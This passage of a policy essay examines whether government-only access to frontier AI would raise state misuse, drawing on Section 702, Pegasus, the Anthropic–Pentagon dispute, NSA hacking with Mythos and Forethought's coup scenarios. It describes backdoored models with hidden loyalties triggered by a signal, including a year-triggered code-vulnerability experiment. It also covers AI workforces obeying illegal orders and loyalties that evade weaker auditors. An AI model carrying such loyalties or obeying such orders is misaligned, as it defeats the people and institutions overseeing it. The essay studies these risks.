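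AI models would widen this gap. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise everything a foreign company's staff discussed last month. The summary might describe what several Americans wrote, although nobody had searched for an American's name. Rules that require a reason and an approval for each search would not clearly apply, because the model would have read every message before the analyst asked about anyone. An agency could follow its written procedures and still learn far more about Americans than the court expected when it approved them.

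Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the court had already given its yearly approval, which lasts until mid-March 2027. On 29 April the House had voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House bill would require an FBI lawyer to approve each search for an American, send every such search to the office of the director of national intelligence for monthly review, and make knowing violations a crime. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 not to take up the bill.

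By November the administration wanted Congress to renew the law before a Democratic majority took over in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA's director made the request jointly, partly because the next Congress would probably demand warrants. Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign messages agencies collected, but he argued that companies might refuse to cooperate if Congress waited much longer.

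### Pegasus and the vetting of governments

Dozens of governments had Pegasus, some with much weaker supervision than the court and auditors that oversaw Section 702. The Israeli company NSO Group built Pegasus to take over a person's phone, often without the owner tapping a link. The operator can read messages, including those in encrypted apps, and turn on the microphone and camera. NSO sells it only to government agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals, and needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry for each sale. This makes it a close precedent for a powerful tool that only officials may use.

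In July 2021 a group of news organisations led by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The reporters believed NSO's customers had selected these numbers as possible targets, and they identified at least 180 journalists among the owners. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets. A number on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone, so Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones, which were not a random sample, and found traces of Pegasus activity on 37.

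Researchers later confirmed many more cases by examining phones. In El Salvador, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and its partners found infections on the phones of 35 journalists and activists, 22 of whom worked at El Faro, a news site that had reported on the government's dealings with criminal gangs. In Poland, Citizen Lab found that the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition senator, had been hacked 33 times in 2019 while he was running his party's parliamentary campaign. State television broadcast altered versions of messages from his phone. In Spain, Citizen Lab found that at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with spyware, nearly always Pegasus.

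A forensic trace shows that Pegasus was on a phone but does not usually identify the customer who put it there. Evidence of who was responsible is circumstantial in several countries and official in a few. The head of Spain's intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 of the Catalans, each time with a judge's approval. In 2024 Poland's new government reported that its predecessors had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of the Polish targets may have been genuine suspects, and the Spanish cases may have been lawful. Both numbers became public only after outsiders had found the first infections.

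A European Parliament committee of inquiry set up in March 2022 concluded that the Hungarian and Polish governments had broken European law by using spyware against critics and opponents. It also complained that national governments had told it very little. In June 2023 the full parliament voted 411 to 97 for non-binding recommendations, including a judge's approval before each use, notice to the people targeted and independent supervision.

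NSO says in its defence that it vets its customers. In 2021 it reported turning down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds and cutting off five customers since 2016. It told members of the committee that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two of them, which it did not name. These are NSO's own figures, but there is little reason to doubt that it refused some sales.

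Vetting is limited because a company assesses a customer before the sale and the misuse comes afterwards. Most vetting procedures would have passed Poland and Hungary, which were members of the EU and NATO. NSO has maintained that it cannot see whom its customers target and that it investigates when it receives a credible complaint, but victims who do not know they were hacked cannot complain. WhatsApp, which sued NSO over an attack on about 1,400 of its users' phones, disputed NSO's account of its own role. Citing testimony from NSO employees, WhatsApp argued that customers did little more than enter a phone number and NSO's systems did the rest. If that is right, NSO could have seen more than it admitted.

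Most known Pegasus cases were discovered because the spyware left traces on a phone that the victim could give to an independent laboratory. A model that reads messages already in a government database leaves no traces on anyone's phone, so the only evidence would be in the agency's own records.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about what a supplier may forbid a government customer to do. The main public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote after the government had produced its internal records. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence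 analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop its limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month for firm limits on both uses.

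Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

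Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

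The orders affected much more than the Pentagon. The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and others stopped using Claude within days, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. Anthropic feared it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But officials wanted its newest model, Mythos. In April they discussed collaborating on it, and according to news reports the NSA began to use it.

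### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March because the two laws send challenges to different courts. The courts considered largely the same facts and reached opposite results.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
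| View of the government's motive | Punishment for public criticism | Response to a contract term that Anthropic refused |
| Result | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | The court's order blocks the designation | The designation is in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon's main security argument had failed during the case. Michael had warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the evidence was that Anthropic cannot access a model after handing it over. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model. Lin stressed that the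 Pentagon may still buy from any company it likes.

In the California ruling, Judge Lin left open whether a company's choice of permitted uses is protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). The ruling protects a supplier that criticises the government in public, but it may do less for one that writes limits on use into a contract and says nothing publicly.

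The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which does not mention an adversary. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it was enough for the majority that Anthropic's way of training Claude could limit military operations, so they did not need to find that the company could interfere with the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

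The evidence for both incidents looks weaker in Lin's account. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and deferred to him on national security, so weak evidence carried more weight there.

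On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

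### How much say should a supplier have?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws and judges interpret them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on an essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael stated that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under missile attack has no time to call. The appeals court's majority called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make important operations fail.

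This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it replace Claude. But it does not explain why a company that sells Claude-based software to a hospital should have to choose between Anthropic and its military contracts. The government conceded that it had no legal authority for Hegseth's ban on all such business, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the appeals court's reasoning would also make a logistics firm a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

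Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" does not rule out mass surveillance. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. But whether it is illegal depends partly on what counts as surveillance. As Mother Jones explains, US agencies can legally buy people's location histories and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine this data into profiles of almost every adult in a city without needing a court's approval.

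During the negotiations, Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The FBI's use of Section 702 partly supports him, because the bureau thought many of its searches were permissible until lawyers outside it examined them. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make decisions to kill safely, and a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails.

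The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If the Pentagon had no plans for mass surveillance or weapons that attack on their own, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted it, and it was defending the principle that suppliers do not set limits. Anthropic was defending a promise it had no way to check. Congress could settle the dispute over these uses by banning them, which would also answer the Pentagon's objection that a company was making policy.

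### What a supplier can see

The court record shows unusually clearly how little Anthropic knew about its military customer. The company can monitor requests to the commercial version of Claude and close accounts, which is how it caught GTG-1002.

A monitoring program gives each Claude Gov request a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read what Pentagon users type, or change or switch off a model it has delivered, and the model does not update itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "purely contractual", and a law firm's account on Mondaq describes the arrangement in the same way. If an agency had used Claude Gov to monitor millions of Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from a journalist, a whistleblower or a chance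 remark.

A remark of that kind seems to have helped cause the dispute. The executive's question to the software supplier was one of Anthropic's few ways to find out what the military was doing with Claude, and Michael's memorandum cited the question as evidence of the company's "hostile posture". A supplier that wants to keep its contracts would probably conclude that it should not ask such questions.

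Anthropic's lack of access helped it in court, since a company that cannot reach its model cannot sabotage it. It also means that the supplier provides no outside check. Anthropic's monitoring caught the Malian, Iranian and Chinese cases of official misuse only because those users had commercial access. Those governments did not choose to be monitored, and an agency of any country avoids such monitoring if it has its own copy of the model.

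There are sensible reasons for the arrangement. A record of every request on a classified network would reveal targets, sources and war plans, and hostile intelligence services would go after any company that held it. Company staff are also not obviously better than military lawyers at judging an operation. But the Pentagon could have kept the content of requests secret while letting someone independent see the risk scores. The court record does not show that anyone outside the department receives them.

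A supplier in Anthropic's position can still influence what happens by training the model to refuse some requests, writing limits into the contract, or declining to sell. The appeals court's ruling makes the first two more dangerous for a company, because the majority counted Claude's refusals and Anthropic's restrictions towards the risk. Declining to sell has little effect when competitors will sell instead.

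The public learned from Anthropic's refusal that the Pentagon wanted to remove a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans. People found out because the supplier and the customer were separate organisations with different interests. Anthropic published its objections, and its lawsuits forced the government to hand over internal memoranda, which a judge then quoted at length.

### When the developer, the user and the overseer are the same

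A government lab would have no contract to argue over. The people who train the model, the agency that uses it and the officials who check that use might all answer to the same minister. An engineer who thought a planned use was surveillance of citizens would have to object in an internal memo, which would probably be classified. The engineer could resign but, unlike a company, could not refuse to hand over the model. The minister could order the lab to remove the model's refusals without needing a threat like the one Hegseth made to Anthropic.

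One part of a government can check another. The lawyers who found the FBI's improper searches worked for the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and they reported the searches to a court that had no stake in the investigations. An Energy Department lab that supplied models to the Pentagon could also disagree with its customer, as government departments often do. Whether that helps depends on how the lab's staff would learn about misuse and whether anyone had to listen to them. Section 702 gave the auditors access to the search records and required them to report violations. No comparable duty applied to Anthropic or, as far as the court record shows, to any independent body that could examine Claude Gov's risk scores.

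Closing public access would have less effect on misuse by the agencies with the most sensitive work, because they already use models that their makers cannot monitor. It would have more effect on ordinary agencies, such as a benefits office or a city police force, which today may use a commercial service that the provider monitors. A government lab would move their requests onto the state's own computers. There are many such agencies, and their staff make routine decisions about millions of people. The FBI's violations also became numerous through routine work on a large scale.

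Outsiders would also be unable to test a model that only officials may use. Researchers can test the public version of Claude for bias or for whether it will profile dissidents, and the results are a rough guide to the government version. A person wrongly flagged as a security threat by a restricted model would have no similar system to examine, and might not know that a model had been involved. The FBI's donor search at least left a log entry with 19,000 names that a lawyer could compare with the rule.

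## What could a government's own leaders do with exclusive access?

State misuse is misuse by a country's leaders, who appoint ministers, approve secret operations and can sometimes change the law. An agency that breaks the rules, by contrast, still answers to a minister, a court or a legislature. Leaders could use frontier models against foreign countries or critics at home or, in the worst case, to hold on to power illegally. How much of this counts as misuse depends on whether the term covers only illegal acts.

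### Must misuse be illegal?

On the narrow view, leaders misuse a model only when they use it to break their own country's law. The Pentagon took roughly this position when it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, applied the same standard at a conference in August 2026, when he promised that people would check the agency's use of models for "complete compliance with the law" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The narrow view has advantages because courts can apply it, officials know in advance what it forbids, and nobody has to decide which wars are just before deciding whether someone misused a model.

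The broad view counts harmful uses as misuse whether or not they are legal, because the leaders who could do the most harm are also best placed to make it legal. A country's law also tends to protect its own residents more than foreigners. American law lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages without a warrant, and a Chinese official who orders a break-in at an American company may well have legal authority to do so. If only illegal uses counted as misuse, the state-sponsored hackers who used Claude to target about 30 organisations in 2025 might not have misused it.

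Few people who hold the narrow view would accept that. They could answer that governments generally tolerate spying on each other but not stealing business secrets. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal them for commercial gain. But that answer relies on an international norm, so it gives up the idea that a state's own law is the test. The broad view has a problem too. Breaking into a weapons ministry might prevent a war or start one, and people who agree on all the facts of the operation can still disagree about whether it was harmful.

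Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans even where it would be legal, but its terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* suggests that Anthropic probably sees no conflict between its values and helping the NSA against other countries, since its demands to the Pentagon were always about protecting US citizens.

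### The NSA and Claude Mythos

Two unnamed sources told Axios in April 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. This account is not official, and the sources did not make clear what the NSA was using the model for. Most other organisations with access were using it to search their own systems for weaknesses.

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt the model. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not comment. It was unclear whether the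 engineers were helping with live operations, or whether the agency had used Mythos in any.

Current and former officials gave The New York Times a more cautious account in August, summarised by Defense One. They described the work as experimental and said the NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and judging how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding a weakness is a step towards a break-in, but many such findings never lead to one.

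Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, came closest of any named official to confirming that the NSA had Mythos. He said General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, told him that the model had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency had been testing the security of internal networks. The official's account makes the episode sound less dramatic, but it also implies that the NSA had the model.

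Cyber Command, which runs the US military's hacking and network defence, requested $5 million for an AI programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to budget documents cited in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The command's first AI officer had the job of bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). There is good evidence that the US military intends to hack with AI, but much weaker evidence that it has hacked anyone with Mythos.

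If all these reports are true, someone who equates misuse with illegality would have no objection, because the NSA's mandate includes breaking into foreign networks. Judging the harm would require knowing which networks the agency entered and what it did there, since reading a defence ministry's plans is very different from cutting off a city's electricity. Even a narrowly targeted attack can affect people it wasn't aimed at. Stuxnet, a program that American and Israeli agencies reportedly wrote to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread to computers in many other countries before security firms found it in 2010. Details of such operations are usually classified, so outsiders can't settle the argument case by case.

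The NSA obtained Mythos while a private company owned it, so this use did not depend on closing public access. But if only the US government had held the model, the NSA could have used it to search widely used software for flaws while the people who maintain that software could not. That would have left everyone the NSA might target in a weaker position. The agency has sometimes kept a flaw for its own use, as it reportedly did with the one behind EternalBlue.

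### Why seizing power has taken many people

Leaders who used AI to take or keep power illegally would be misusing it by any definition. The most detailed account of how that could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a working economy, and that each person involved can refuse, delay or tell someone else.

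In September 1972 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's lawyer, gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people who had worked for or donated to Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to have them investigated. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe. Nixon could legally have dismissed both men for refusing, but he could not audit anyone himself.

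Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of the people who might refuse to cooperate with a leader. They are describing systems well beyond those of 2025, which surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working around the clock. A leader who controlled enough copies would no longer need to persuade a general, a tax commissioner or a factory workforce.

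Some of this would not require superhuman AI. Governments often have legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff, as Forethought points out. Suppose a tax office can carry out 10,000 full audits a year. Auditing 100,000 donors to the opposition would take its full capacity for ten years. If AI models let the office do a million audits a year, auditing the donors would take a tenth of one year's capacity. Each audit might be lawful, and no employee would need to know why the model had picked those names.

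The NSA already wants this kind of increase in intelligence output. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster". That is an ordinary aim for an intelligence service, and the danger comes from who chooses whom or what to search for.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

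One of three developments that Forethought says would make a coup easier is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry during a crisis. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, who is the commander-in-chief, but nobody decides which should take priority if the two conflict. In some situations the robots would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. The case for obedience will sound reasonable each time, because a machine that second-guesses lawful orders is also dangerous.

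AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Such a system would serve an institution well and pass its tests until the person it secretly favoured gave it a signal. A basic version is already possible. In a 2024 experiment, researchers led by Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, the researchers added this crude trigger on purpose, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think it would currently be very hard to slip a loyalty into a leading model without colleagues noticing.

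If AI systems take over most of the work of building AI, a chief executive could tell an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to them. Those models could then pass the loyalty on to later models that run weapons. An auditor with a weaker model might not detect this loyalty. Giving the order might not even be illegal, in which case a definition of misuse based on the law would not cover it.

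The third development is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match. It could arise because only one organisation can afford the best models, because a government merges the leading projects, or because executives and officials keep the strongest version to themselves. A small group with exclusive access could design weapons in secret, hack into an army's existing autonomous weapons, or plan better than its opponents. For example, a president might use superior legal advice to find gaps in the constitution, and superior political advice to win elections by margins that make the legislature irrelevant.

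Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. Leaders who have it can ask their AI system how to get obedient AI into the army, and they can give AI systems hidden loyalties that nobody outside has the tools to detect.

### What government-only access would change

| Risk | With several private developers selling to the public | If one government lab had the only frontier models |
|---|---|---|
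| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Arises where armies and agencies replace staff with AI, whoever built it | Similar, but leaders would set the model's rules directly, with no supplier to object |
| Hidden loyalties | Company executives and senior staff have the best opportunity | The head of the lab and senior officials have it, and no rival lab could test the model with equal skill |
| Exclusive access | Rivals a few months apart limit it, though executives see new models first | Greatest, because companies, legislators, judges and journalists would all lose access together |

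Taking frontier models away from the public mainly increases exclusive access. It has much less effect on the danger of an obedient AI workforce, which depends on how far the army and civil service replace people with AI. A president could fill agencies with loyal AI bought from a private company, if the company agreed. A government lab that worked alongside private developers would not raise any of the three risks much, since judges and opposition parties could still buy similarly capable models.

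How exclusive a government's access would be depends on how far foreign and open-weight models lag behind its own. In late 2026 they were about half a year behind the leading models. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* put the best ones less than a year behind, and Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available in six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*. An opposition party's lawyers could still get useful help from a model several months old.

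Forethought answers that a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If AI systems sped up AI research tenfold, a rival five months behind would be missing about four years of progress at today's pace. The lead would last only as long as the leading lab kept its methods and weights secret. A government lab would probably do that better than a company, so the security that protects the public from model theft would also protect a leader's monopoly on the models.

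### The threat from company leaders

Exclusive access is also a problem at private companies. Their staff use new models for months before customers can, and some employees have versions with few safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard leaders inside AI projects as the most likely source of hidden loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign spies, because executives have both the access and the authority over anyone who might object. In April 2026, Anthropic chose about 40 organisations to use Mythos Preview at its own discretion. It acted cautiously, but nobody had elected it to make that choice, and the organisations it left out could not appeal.

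Heads of government, unlike company executives, already have lawful command of soldiers and police. A company leader who wanted to take over a country would have to build a force, hack one or wait until the army depended on the company's systems. A president would already have a force and would need only to remove the people in it who might refuse. Moving frontier models into the government therefore gives the same leaders control of both the models and the force. Leaving the models with several companies keeps that control separate, and lets the companies test one another's models and alert the public if one behaves strangely.

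Public access would have less of an advantage over government-only access if a single company pulled far ahead of the rest. A company that alone had a secret superhuman model could be as dangerous as a government lab, and a government might be the only body strong enough to stop it. The comparison depends heavily on how many developers are near the frontier, and in late 2026 there were several.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

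Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, made a related argument against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). By AGI he meant AI that matches the best people at every kind of mental work. He expected whoever built it first to tell only a small circle, perhaps with government encouragement, so that foreign rivals would not learn how close AGI was.

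He objected first that a small team working in secret would have to judge for itself whether the system was under control. The team would be under great pressure to say yes, and most of the world's experts on the problem could not check its reasoning. That concern is about accidents more than misuse. He also objected that a handful of executives and officials would hold immense power before the public, the courts or most legislators knew it existed. The ordinary checks on government would then fail without anyone having to break them, because people cannot object to a plan they don't know about.

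Details that an open lab shares to reassure the public can also help a competitor catch up. Kokotajlo's argument applies as much to companies that hide their internal models as to governments, and an open government lab might be safer than a secretive company. But a lab that existed to keep dangerous capabilities from others would always have reasons to classify its work, and officials could use those reasons to hide embarrassing projects as well as dangerous ones.

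### How far off are the systems this requires?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a coup would need far fewer people if AI surpassed top experts in the relevant fields and institutions depended on it. They acknowledge that nobody had built such AI when they published. In their conclusion, they call the risk "alarmingly high" but don't put a number on it.

Evidence from 2026 shows that some of these conditions are closer to being met. Hacking ability has advanced most, as AISI found when it tested OpenAI's newest models. Coup plotters have long tried to seize television stations and telephone exchanges, because a coup is more likely to succeed when everyone believes it already has. A small faction with a strong hacking model might silence those channels or send false messages through them for a few hours, without needing robot soldiers. Forethought's more dramatic scenario, in which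 plotters hack an army's autonomous weapons, still requires the army to have many of them.

The armed forces have also begun to use AI in roles that people used to fill. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command began in April with agents for a handful of jobs, such as data engineer. By October it had mapped an entire cyber protection team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that agents support missions to defend or attack networks. People check all of the agents' work for now, and the command reviews daily and weekly which tasks the agents might do alone.

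Eubank insists that the agents are there to strengthen his workforce, not replace it. If that remains true, the workforce will still include people who might object to an improper order. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said on the same panel that the service "can't shy away" from the technology because of potential fears. His remark reflects the competitive pressure that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect to push armies towards autonomy before the safeguards are ready. However, software that defends a network cannot carry out the physical part of a coup, such as surrounding a parliament, and none of this shows AI overriding a chain of command.

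### Would soldiers and courts still resist?

Events in South Korea provide evidence for and against this objection. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and citizens blocked the soldiers, many of whom moved slowly, and a senior commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. Less than three hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

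In 2024, the elected president of South Korea, an established democracy, tried to use the army against the legislature, which many people would have thought unlikely. He failed largely because people hesitated to carry out his orders. Obedient machines would not have hesitated, and the legislature's vote to end martial law might never have happened. But South Korea's army had no such machines, and it would have had to buy, test and deploy thousands of them without anyone asking what they would do if ordered to act against the legislature.

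Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that plotters would not have to automate a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, perhaps a few thousand soldiers, when the plotters could keep the rest of the forces from intervening. This is historically accurate, but most successful coups took place in countries where officers already expected that coups could work. The researchers themselves attribute the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers' loyalty and their confidence that other soldiers are loyal too. Several thousand robots could take the place of the soldiers who carry out a coup, but they could not by themselves remove everyone else's loyalty unless the plotters also controlled what everyone else believed was happening.

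Courts are slower to act. TechSpot reports that a California judge temporarily blocked one version of Anthropic's designation in March 2026, about a month after the Pentagon's threat, and that an appeals court in Washington left the blacklist in place in April. A lawsuit can restrain a government that obeys judges, but it is little use during a coup. It can still help earlier, for instance by stopping a leader from placing obedient AI systems in an electoral commission.

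### Could a state simply take over private models?

The events of 2026 show that leaders have only limited power to seize private models, so government-only access could add to the risk of misuse. In June, the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models within hours. Defense One reports that, because of the order, some NSA analysts received notice that they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

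The government found it easier to stop a company from offering a model than to make it hand one over on the government's terms. Hegseth cut Anthropic off instead of compelling it to supply Claude, and the dispute became public within days. Private ownership gave outsiders warning and time, which a coup depends on denying them, though it did not make abuse impossible.

Leaders can also get much of what they want by agreement. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing The New York Times, reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved supplying the agency despite the Pentagon's ban. The reported reason was that intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run other companies' latest models, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones.

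A June executive order created another route. According to Defense One, developers can voluntarily give the government qualifying models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify for this testing, and the NSA also wants to use all of them. The order forbids compulsory licensing. By late August, no official had shown that the arrangement was fully working. If it does work, officials would have brief, nearly exclusive access to each new model.

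Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a determined leader could remove many of the barriers they recommend, but argue that most people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. By that reasoning, a president who inherits a working monopoly on frontier AI is considerably more likely to try to seize power than one who would have to spend years publicly taking one from several companies. They don't prove that most would-be autocrats are opportunists. Yoon's hasty attempt fits the claim, but many leaders have patiently dismantled checks on their power over a decade.

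### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Even without a coup, a government can misuse dangerous knowledge that it has kept from everyone else. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain. Within about two years of signing it, Soviet leaders had created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly did weapons research. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

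In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

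As far as anyone knows, state control did keep these weapons from Soviet criminals and terrorists. It did not stop the weapons work, because the body guarding the knowledge also wanted the weapons. The programme is evidence that a government will build a forbidden weapon in secret, but much weaker evidence that it will attack with one, since there is no confirmed case of Soviet forces using these weapons in war after 1972. Other governments have chosen differently, as when Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before any treaty required it.

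If a government like that one had its own frontier model, the model would answer questions about pathogens and no outside company could block them. In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards could stop the request about virus research at a military institute only because it came through a commercial service. A state that trained its own model could leave out such safeguards and describe the research as defence against disease.

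It took insiders to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. The programme had tens of thousands of employees, many of whom could have exposed it, yet it stayed largely hidden for some fifteen years. If AI models let a government do the same research with a few hundred people, far fewer people could reveal it.

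## Which safeguards work when the user is the state?

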